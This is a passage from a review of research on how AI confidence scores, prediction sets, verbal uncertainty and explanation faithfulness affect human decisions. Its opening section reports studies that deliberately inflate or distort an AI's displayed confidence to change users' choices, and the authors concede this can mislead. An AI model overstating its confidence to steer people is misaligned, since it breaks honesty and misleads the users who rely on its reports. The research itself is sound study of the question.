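Exaggerated confidence sometimes helps. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that developers should optimise a confidence score for its effect on people's decisions, even if that makes it less accurate as a probability. They tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's income. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

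The researchers first collected several thousand decisions and trained a model to predict how people respond to advice. Participants knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time, but they changed their responses in only about half the cases. The researchers then used the model to find the distortion that would lead to the best final decisions. If A is the log odds of the original advice, the displayed probability is:

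g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−sign(A) × (α|A| + β)])

A larger α makes displayed confidence rise faster, and β sets its minimum. With β = 1, for example, displayed confidence never falls below 73%. The best values raised the displayed confidence without changing the recommended answer or the order of the scores.

In a new experiment with 50 people per task, half saw the original advice and half saw the distorted version. The distortion improved final accuracy on nearly all tasks. It also helped participants in the UK, whose accuracy was 8.5 points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities. The improvement was significant across both countries.

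This probably happens because people give good advice too little weight. For example, a user might be right 64% of the time but feel 75% sure. A calibrated score of 70% would not persuade this user, even though following the advice would be better. An inflated score of 80% would, but inflation can also persuade the user to accept advice that is right only 55% of the time, so it helps only if the AI is usually more accurate than the user.

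The results fit this explanation. The gains were largest for paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%, and for cities (87% against 71%). They were smaller for sarcasm and income, where the advice was only 5 to 8 percentage points more accurate than people. In the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, where overconfidence did harm, the AI was also only about 5 points more accurate than people.

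Dhuliawala and colleagues reply that Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study effects over time. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they never discovered a confident error. In the betting game, people lowered their bets because they discovered such errors. Fregosi and colleagues object that exaggerated confidence could increase automation bias when stakes are high. Their own data support this only weakly, because their labels often reversed the order of right and wrong answers, which the distortion never does.

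Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their advice can mislead users and say that the method is not suitable for practical use. Their experiment is good evidence that calibration alone does not guarantee the best decisions, but it does not show that exaggerated confidence would keep working once users noticed it.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) distort confidence scores to compensate for how people react to probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people treat very small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If people react to 90% as though it were 80%, a system can display 90% when the true probability is 80%.

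They tested this in two experiments, one on rain forecasts and one on loans. In the first, 150 people said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a forecast. Calibration reduced the forecasting model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions still did not follow the predictions closely. Adding the prospect-theory correction significantly increased the correlation between decisions and predictions in both experiments. Trust ratings again did not differ between versions.

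Nizri and colleagues show that changing the displayed probabilities can alter behaviour without altering trust ratings, as in the photograph experiment. A higher correlation does not prove that the decisions were better, because whether to cancel plans at a 40% chance of rain depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

### When a calibrated score and a user's own judgement conflict

A score can be perfectly calibrated, and the user can read it correctly, and the two can still combine badly. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed why. They assume that a rational user who would call a mole a melanoma at some level of their own suspicion and of the AI's confidence would also do so if either were higher. This seems hard to dispute, but an invented example with 1,000 moles shows how it can fail:

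| AI's probability of melanoma | User's own suspicion | Moles | Melanomas | Share that are melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 60% | Low | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 60% | High | 200 | 80 | 40% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 600 moles it gives a 10% chance of being melanomas are melanomas, as are 240 of the 400 it gives a 60% chance. The user's suspicion is also informative, since overall 40% of the moles that look suspicious to the user are melanomas, compared with 27.5% of the others.

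But when the AI gives a mole 60%, the danger is greater if the user is not suspicious. This could happen if a harmless dark colour makes the user suspicious and also raises the network's estimate. Dark moles may then get 60% because of their colour, while pale moles get it because of more dangerous signs.

The best policy is to call a mole a melanoma only when the AI gives 60% and the user's own suspicion is low. It would be right in 82% of cases, but no rational user would adopt it, because it means becoming less willing to diagnose melanoma as their own suspicion grows. The best a rational user can do is call every mole the AI rates at 60% a melanoma, which is right in 78% of cases.

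The missing property is confidence alignment, the degree to which the AI's confidence and the user's own confidence, taken together, rise with the true probability. The maximum alignment error measures the worst violation:

maximum alignment error = max over h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′ of [P(Y = 1 | A = a, H = h) − P(Y = 1 | A = a′, H = h′)]

Y = 1 means the outcome occurs, such as a mole being a melanoma. A is the AI's confidence in that outcome, and H is the user's confidence before seeing the AI's. The formula applies to pairs of situations in which both confidences are at least as high in the second as in the first, but the outcome is less likely in the second. In the example, the error is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40.

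If there are no such pairs, some rational policy is also the best policy. Otherwise, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that the unavoidable loss is at most proportional to the error. When right decisions score 1 and wrong ones 0, the limit is 2.5 times the error. This limit is very loose, since it would allow a loss of 100 percentage points in the example, where the actual loss is 4 points.

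The proposed remedy is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's score separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the system would replace the 60% with 80% for users with low suspicion and 40% for users with high suspicion. A user who then diagnosed melanoma whenever the score was above 50% would reach 82%. The method requires an answer-first interface because the system needs the user's confidence before it can display a score.

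Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez present the theory partly to explain the benefit of uncalibrated advice. The theory explains why calibration may not be enough, but it can't explain why exaggerated scores helped. Exaggerating the scores kept them in the same order, so the alignment error didn't change. People's tendency to underweight good advice is a better explanation.

### The card-game test of confidence alignment

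Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested whether alignment matters in practice with an online card game played by 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and stated their confidence that it was red. Then they saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change both answers.

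For each probability the AI gave, half the piles contained more red cards than that probability implied and half contained fewer, by equal amounts, so the AI was perfectly calibrated. The researchers varied alignment by manipulating which cards participants saw. Each of the four groups had about 100 people, and another 302 people supplied the data used to adjust the AI's scores in the fourth group.

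| Cards shown to participants | AI's scores | Maximum alignment error |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI's probability | Original | 0.20 |
| Biased away from the AI's probability | Original | 0.10 |
| Unbiased | Original | 0.06 |
| Biased towards the AI's probability | Adjusted by multicalibration | 0.12 |

The researchers counted how often people's final guess was the more common colour in the pile, which is the best possible guess. When their first guess was the wrong colour, people in the two better-aligned groups made the best final guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the group with an error of 0.20.

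Alignment may not explain all of that difference, because the groups also saw different cards. If a pile is mostly red but the AI's probability favours black, cards biased towards that probability will make black look more likely to the participant too. The AI then confirms the participant's mistake. With the other two ways of showing cards, the AI more often contradicts a wrong first guess, which gives people a chance to correct it.

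The fourth group allows a cleaner comparison with the first, because both saw cards selected in the same way and only the AI's scores differed. Multicalibration cut the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved the rate of best guesses by just 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was already the best one and weak otherwise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect larger gains from finer adjustment with more data. For now, the evidence that misalignment can limit users is much stronger than the evidence that developers can repair it.

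### Users' own confidence drifts towards the AI's

Multicalibration also assumes that users' own confidence stays as it was when the developer collected the data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that it changes when people work with an AI. They use the term "confidence alignment" too, but to mean that the user's confidence and the AI's become more similar, regardless of the true probability.

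In one experiment, 270 people predicted whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%. People were right about 64% of the time. In the second stage, participants stated their confidence in each prediction before seeing the AI's answer.

Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's and stayed closer in the third stage, after the AI was removed. The shift was similar whether the AI advised participants, acted as an equal partner or made the decision while they watched. Immediate feedback weakened the shift, and with feedback the gap between participants' confidence and the AI's was not significantly smaller in the third stage than in the first.

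This drift towards the AI's confidence level made most people's calibration worse, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident in the second stage but still less confident than the AI. In the first stage, more accurate people tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no significant relationship in the later stages.

The experiment does not prove that people were imitating the AI. Everyone worked with the same AI, and most people started out less confident than it was, so a general rise in confidence from practice would also have brought their confidence closer to the AI's. Li and colleagues point out that some of the most confident participants became less so, but unusually high ratings often fall when measured again. Adding a second group with a less confident AI would have been a better test.

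If the drift is real, a participant's confidence before seeing the advice on case 30 of an answer-first study may already reflect the advice on the first 29. Researchers who need to know how confident people are without AI should measure this before showing them any of the AI's scores. A developer who adjusts scores to users' confidence may have to repeat the adjustment once users are familiar with the system.

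## Uncertainty shown as sets of answers, in words or as highlights

An interface can also convey uncertainty without a percentage for the whole answer, by listing several possible answers, wording an answer cautiously, highlighting the doubtful parts of a text or reporting how often the AI was right on similar cases. Some of these formats don't provide the numerical score for every answer that ECE and AUC need, so evaluating the system requires other measures.

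### How to build a conformal prediction set

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of possible answers. The developer chooses a tolerable error rate, α, and the method guarantees that the coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, will be at least 1 − α on average.

Suppose the developer of a skin-lesion classifier sets α to 0.2, for 80% coverage.

1. The developer collects calibration data, which are labelled photographs that played no part in training. There are nine here, though real systems need far more. The network gives the true diagnoses probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
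2. Each photograph's score is 1 minus that probability, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.90. The threshold is the score at rank (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of photographs. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 0.70.
3. For a new photograph, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

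| New photograph | Mole | Melanoma | Other | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 | Melanoma |
| B | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.04 | Mole, melanoma |
| C | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 | Mole, melanoma |

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other nine, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds however bad the network is, but the sets must be large if the network is bad. Sets that list every diagnosis always have 100% coverage, so coverage means little without the average set size.

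Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that people sometimes take the coverage guarantee to apply to the particular set they see, when it holds only on average across sets. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) adds that the guarantee does not apply to single-answer sets taken separately. For example, coverage is 80% overall if half the sets contain a single diagnosis that is right 70% of the time and the other half are longer and include the right diagnosis 90% of the time.

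### Experiments with prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested the method in a preregistered experiment, with the main analyses fixed in advance. Participants named objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the three-answer lists. Participants knew the coverage but saw no probabilities or ranking.

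| Task | Model's top answer right | Coverage of sets | Average set size | Gain over no help (d) | Gain over three answers (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Here d is the difference in average accuracy, measured in standard deviations. All six gains were significant. Sets clearly saved time only in the names task. In the emotions task, people without help were fastest on average.

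People shown sets were still less accurate than the model alone on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59% of the time and the model 67%. The three-answer lists hid the model's ranking, so the experiment does not show that sets are better than an ordinary confidence score.

Sets helped most when they contained a single answer. People without help also did worse on the items that had larger sets, so users get the largest sets on the items they find hardest.

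In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) compared sets with displays that included probabilities. They recruited 600 people to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no help, and each of the others saw either the model's top answer, its top ten or a conformal set. On ordinary images, people who saw sets were as accurate as those who saw the other two displays, or less accurate. On images the researchers had degraded with effects such as blur or frost, sets had some advantage, especially when they were small.

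The degraded images differ from the calibration data, so the guarantee does not apply to them. For the hardest of these images, the sets still contained the right label 90% of the time, compared with 20% for the top-ten lists, but the sets had 91 labels on average. Zhang and colleagues also asked participants how much they would pay to keep their display, and the amounts were roughly equal for all three displays.

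There is little evidence on trust. Zhang and colleagues mention an experiment by Babbar and colleagues in which people reported more trust with conformal sets than with a single answer, but each group had only 15 people.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found that sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Giving every group the same coverage, a common remedy for unfairness, widened this difference in their experiments. Raising coverage for a difficult group adds answers to its sets, which makes them less helpful, while the easy group's sets shrink. The researchers recommend equalising set size instead.

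### Choosing from a set

Even when a set contains the right answer, the user still has to decide which answer to choose. Hullman and colleagues contrast sets with calibrated probabilities, which a doctor can use directly to weigh the harm of a missed melanoma against that of an unnecessary biopsy. In the example above, photographs B and C have the same set, so a doctor who sees only the set cannot tell that the probability of melanoma is 31% for one and 65% for the other.

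Hullman and colleagues conclude that the best way to use a set is not well defined. One consistent policy is to prepare for the worst, for example by referring every patient whose set includes melanoma. They cite a proof that sets are optimal for such cautious decision-makers, but many users have other priorities. Sets may still help experts by narrowing their attention to a few possibilities, which they can judge using knowledge the model lacks.

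The value of a set therefore depends on the user's knowledge. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) illustrates this with two simulated users. An expert verifier recognises the right answer whenever the set contains it, so its accuracy equals the coverage. A random guesser picks any member of the set, so its accuracy also depends on the set's size. In the emotions task, the three-answer lists contained the right answer 94% of the time, so a verifier would have been right in 94% of cases and a guesser in 31%. Real participants were right in 55%, so coverage alone greatly overstated how useful the lists were to them.

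### What a language model's wording conveys

Chatbots usually answer in prose, and readers have to infer from it how reliable the answer is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much information about reliability fails to reach the reader.

They computed the model's confidence from its internal probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Both kinds of confidence can then be compared with the same record of right and wrong answers:

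calibration gap = ECE of people's confidence − ECE of the model's confidence

discrimination gap = AUC of the model's confidence − AUC of people's confidence

| Model and questions | Participants | Model's AUC | People's AUC | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 41 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 39 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 42 | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

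People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. People's ECE was much higher than the models', and for multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. That may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

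In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and the length of the explanation. More confident wording and longer explanations both made people more confident. But long explanations did not help people recognise right answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the model's certainty.

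The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They used only the ratings from cases where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. Both gaps were smaller in this subset than with the models' default explanations. This is a simulation, since no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

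Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose another, they were right only 33% of the time. Recognising that an answer is doubtful helps little if a person doesn't know a better one, although it could prompt them to look the question up.

The three models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer models may word their answers differently. Neither of the 2026 experiments described next measures both gaps with a current model.

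### Uncertainty for words, reasoning steps or whole answers

A long answer can be reliable in some places and doubtful in others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show where the uncertainty lies. Each of 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions after reading an answer from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. The text was the same for everyone, but the display of uncertainty differed between four groups of 48:

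- The baseline group saw no uncertainty information.
- The token group saw uncertain words shaded red, based on the probability of each word. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
- The relation group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with an uncertainty score.
- The output group saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer.

Participants could open links or search the web before answering, and the researchers logged both.

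| Display | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Token | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Relation | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Output | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Only the shaded words significantly changed agreement with the AI. Compared with the baseline, they raised it from 83% to 89% when the AI was right and from 52% to 57% when it was wrong. People therefore followed the AI more often but were no better at choosing when to follow it, and their accuracy did not improve.

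The relation display reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the baseline group, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size, because the paper also gives link rates of 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, which cannot average 32%. People who saw the display searched more when the AI was wrong, so their checking was at least partly well directed.

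As in the experiment with city photographs, behaviour changed, but ratings of confidence in the AI did not differ significantly between the groups.

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also looked different and their scores had different sources. The token scores came from word probabilities, while the model stated the other scores itself. Word probabilities can also mislead, since a word may have a low probability just because a synonym would have fitted equally well.

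### Confidence labels and sources on chatbot answers

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested simpler factuality indicators, which are labels meant to help users judge whether an answer is true. Each of 5,151 adults in the United States saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with one of five indicators or none:

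- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- icons for the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again. The type of indicator had a very small effect on trust in the first rating, explaining about 0.3% of the variation. In the second rating, the type of indicator had no significant effect, while the correctness of the answer explained 49% of the variation.

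Indicators could still be useful, because the comparison between types pooled high-confidence and low-confidence versions, whose effects partly cancel out. High confidence raised perceived accuracy to 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. That 0.15 difference is as large as the difference in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers, even though one wrong answer recommended a starting dose five times too high.

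The experiment also paired high and low confidence labels equally often with right and wrong answers, so the labels carried no information about correctness. It therefore measures how strongly a label sways people, not how much an accurate label would help them. Unsurprisingly, a label stops mattering once people know the answer, so a better test of lasting effects would ask them to judge the chatbot's next answer.

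Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and 0.41 points after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for confident errors, but high confidence had made people's first impressions more favourable, so their trust had further to fall.

The eight chatbot users they interviewed also disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how well the answer agreed with the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 85% can mislead a user who doesn't read it as the chance that the answer is right.

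### Accuracy on similar past cases

A system can also report how often it was right on cases like the current one. In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) recommend that designers of medical systems provide this information. They cite a study of 272 people in which it improved decisions, but a statement of the AI's overall accuracy did not.

In that study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), members of the public, not doctors or patients, judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They did 10 practice tasks and 40 scored ones, with feedback after each, and the AI was right 80% of the time. To find similar cases, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict when the AI would be right. The tree sorted the Californians into groups, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the group each person belonged to.

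| Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. An overall accuracy of 80%, like the constant score of 0.70 in the earlier example, cannot show which answers to doubt. People who always followed the AI would have scored only 2 points higher than they would have alone.

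The later paper's summary leaves out that an ordinary confidence score helped at least as much. It also describes information about similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original results contradict this. When the AI was wrong but confident, people who saw accuracy on similar cases had 1.9 times the odds of following the wrong advice compared with people who saw only the AI's answer. People who saw a confidence score had 2.8 times the odds, but the difference between the two displays was not significant.

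The study was also not designed to test which of the two is more informative, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which both were above 80% or both were below it. Self-reported trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Matching the measure to the format

A system-side measure is most useful when it describes what the user actually sees.

| Format | System-side measures |
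|---|---|
| Set of answers | Coverage and average set size, overall and for each group; accuracy of single-answer sets |
| Confidence score | ECE and AUC |
| Wording | Share of right answers for each phrase |
| Highlighted words or steps | AUC for separating correct words or steps from wrong ones |
| Accuracy on similar cases | ECE and AUC of the displayed rates, on new cases |

When uncertainty is expressed in words, researchers also need to know what probability readers attach to each phrase. If answers that begin "I am somewhat sure" are right 60% of the time but readers put the chance at 80%, the phrase overstates the model's reliability by 20 percentage points. This can happen even if the internal score behind the phrase is perfectly calibrated. Reducing that score to three phrases also makes it less able to separate right answers from wrong ones, so researchers should compute the AUC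 from the phrases as well as from the score.

An AUC for whole answers doesn't measure whether highlights fall on the errors. To test that, someone first has to mark the errors in each text. Villavicencio and colleagues did not test their highlights this way, so it is unclear whether the highlights failed to help because people used them badly or because the highlights marked the wrong words.

Rates for similar cases should come from data the model was not trained on. The model in the income study was right on 90% of its training cases but only 80% of new ones, so rates based on the training cases would have made it look more reliable than it was.

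## Whether more faithful explanations help users

A faithful explanation reflects what drove the AI's output, even if that output was wrong. Some papers call this property fidelity or correctness. Most of the research concerns feature attributions, such as heatmaps, which assign an importance value to each part of the input, such as a pixel or word. Researchers rarely know the true importance values, so they estimate faithfulness with indirect tests. These tests need explanations that mark parts of the input, so they do not directly apply to a language model's free-text explanations.

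### A deletion test on a five-word sentence

If an explanation marks the inputs that mattered, removing those inputs should change the output. Suppose a classifier reads the review "this film is wonderfully funny" and gives a probability of 0.95 that it is positive. Two explanations rank the words differently:

- Explanation X: funny, wonderfully, film, is, this
- Explanation Y: film, this, is, wonderfully, funny

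In a deletion test, the researcher removes the words one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, and reruns the classifier after each removal. The probabilities here are invented.

| Words removed | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The deletion score is the average probability after the five removals, which is 0.58 for X and 0.84 for Y. Lower is better, so X is more faithful by this test.

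In an insertion test, the researcher instead starts with an empty text and adds the words in order of importance. With X, "funny" alone might bring the probability to 0.88, and the average over all five steps might be 0.93. With Y, the probability stays near 0.50 until the fourth word, and the average is only 0.67. Researchers use the same tests on images, where, according to *xAI-CV* (2025), a good heatmap makes the probability fall quickly in deletion and rise quickly in insertion.

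Other measures test a fixed set of important words, called a rationale. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) defines comprehensiveness as the drop in the model's predicted probability when the rationale is removed. Sufficiency is usually the drop when only the rationale is kept, so a lower value is better. Suppose the rationale is "wonderfully funny", and the probability is 0.95 for the full text, 0.52 without those words and 0.93 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02.

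Researchers can also build a task in which they know which part of the input determines the label, then measure how much of that part the explanation marks. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. A model trained on these reviews was over 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the model's total attention weight, which people often read as a measure of importance. That was barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

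### Why the measures disagree

Faithfulness measures can disagree when several words convey the same information. If an explanation of the film review marks only "funny", that word alone keeps the probability at 0.88, so its sufficiency is an excellent 0.07. But its comprehensiveness is poor, because removing "funny" lowers the probability by only 0.09 while "wonderfully" still conveys praise. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations differently. Infidelity compares the changes in output predicted by the importance values with the actual changes.

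The result also depends on how the researcher removes an input. A text with missing words is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output may change simply because the text is damaged. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) therefore compares deleting words with swapping in words from other texts. It also compares each explanation with random sets of the same number of words. An explanation's win rate is the share of these random sets that it beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

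The study covered seven language models and four tasks. In 5 of 28 comparisons, changing the removal method moved the win rate across the study's 55% threshold for evidence of faithfulness. In the most extreme case, the same explanation method had a win rate of 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. Explanations also did worse than random words in 18 of 56 tests with deletion. A raw deletion score would not show this, because removing almost any words from a short text disrupts the output.

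Measures can also differ in the question they take an explanation to answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2026) that most metrics test whether a heatmap explains a single verdict, such as "dog", and neglect whether it explains why the model chose that verdict over another. The pixels that show an animal is a dog may not be the ones that distinguish it from a wolf.

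A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which test produced it and how that test removed input features. If the score is only weakly related to users' understanding, faithfulness may not help them, or the score may be a poor measure of it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation looks to a person. Researchers often estimate it by comparing the inputs an explanation marks with those a person would mark. In the skin-lesion case, the 90% overlap between the heatmap and the expert's outline measures plausibility. It does not show that the network used the lesion, because the heatmap could mark the lesion even if the network relied on something else, such as the lighting.

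*AttributionLab* (2023) describes how judging a heatmap by whether it marks the expected object misleads in both directions. If a network uses features that people would not, a heatmap that marks the expected object looks right but is wrong, and one that marks something odd may be accurate. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods produced heatmaps that did not depend on the model or on what it had learned. It compared these methods to edge detection, which picks out the outlines in a photograph without a trained model.

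Recent measurements suggest the two properties are largely unrelated. Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with how much an explanation's words overlapped with the words people had marked. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 in each of three models. With about 400 examples per model, the study could easily have missed a correlation below 0.14, but a strong one is very unlikely.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) reports a similar mismatch across models. RoBERTa models had some of the most plausible attributions but often did poorly on circuit retention, a measure of how well a small part of the network preserves the model's behaviour. Several BERT models showed the opposite pattern. This evidence is less direct because circuit retention measures the inside of the network rather than the words that the attributions mark.

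### A controlled test of understanding

To find out whether faithfulness helps users, a researcher has to vary it while keeping everything else about the explanation the same. Baer and colleagues did this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes.

Each curve had 200 points and rose and fell at random. The researchers added a 30-point peak (class A) or valley (class B) somewhere along it. The random part had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap showed where to look but not which class the curve belonged to.

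For one group, the heatmap covered the true region completely. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways, leaving an overlap of 85%, 70% or 55%. Its colours, size and smoothness stayed the same. Participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 curves, learning the answer after each one, and then on 20 more without feedback. This forward simulation task measures understanding, and guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

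| Overlap with true region | Accuracy | Standard deviation | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.24 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.63 | 0.18 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.13 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.53 | 0.13 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The change from 100% to 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Accuracy fell significantly, by 8.1 points, from 85% to 70%. It fell only 1.9 points from 70% to 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

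Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make no difference. But people's accuracy at 70% was only 4 points above guessing, so it could hardly fall further. The first two drops were also similar in size. A steady decline that ends once people are guessing would fit the results just as well.

Some participants learned to predict the AI and others did not, a difference the average scores don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants got at least 80% of the test curves right. The other 28 scored lower, many of them near 50%, because even with a correct heatmap participants still had to work out what the marked region meant. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who succeeded. When asked for the AI's rule, 23 people across all four groups described only the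 heatmap and never mentioned the curve beneath it.

Participants who predicted the AI well also did not always explain its rule correctly. Of the 23 high scorers who saw fully correct heatmaps, 12 named peaks and valleys, 9 named something else, such as a trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words.

Participants also rated the explanations on five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. At 100% overlap, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% still agreed at 55% overlap, where almost everyone was guessing. The ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct (between 0.28 and 0.43), and mainly among the high scorers. In the other groups, most correlations were close to zero.

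The result at 85% is the most informative. If people guessed on 20 curves, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 by chance, so the small differences between people at 70% and 55% were mostly luck, and no rating could have tracked them. At 85%, some people clearly did better than others, but their ratings still did not reflect it.

The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or misleading. The simulated AI was also always right and followed one simple rule. There is no known way to convert real faithfulness scores to this scale of overlap, so a developer can't tell whether an improvement in deletion score is comparable to a step from 70% to 100% overlap or to a much smaller one.

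### Studies that compare existing methods

Other researchers have tested whether existing explanation methods with better computed scores also have better results for users. For *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people, about 720 of whom passed their checks. Each participant saw a classifier's decisions on some images, with heatmaps from one of six methods or none. They then predicted its decisions on new images without any heatmap. This required them to have learned something about the classifier itself, so the outcome measured was again understanding.

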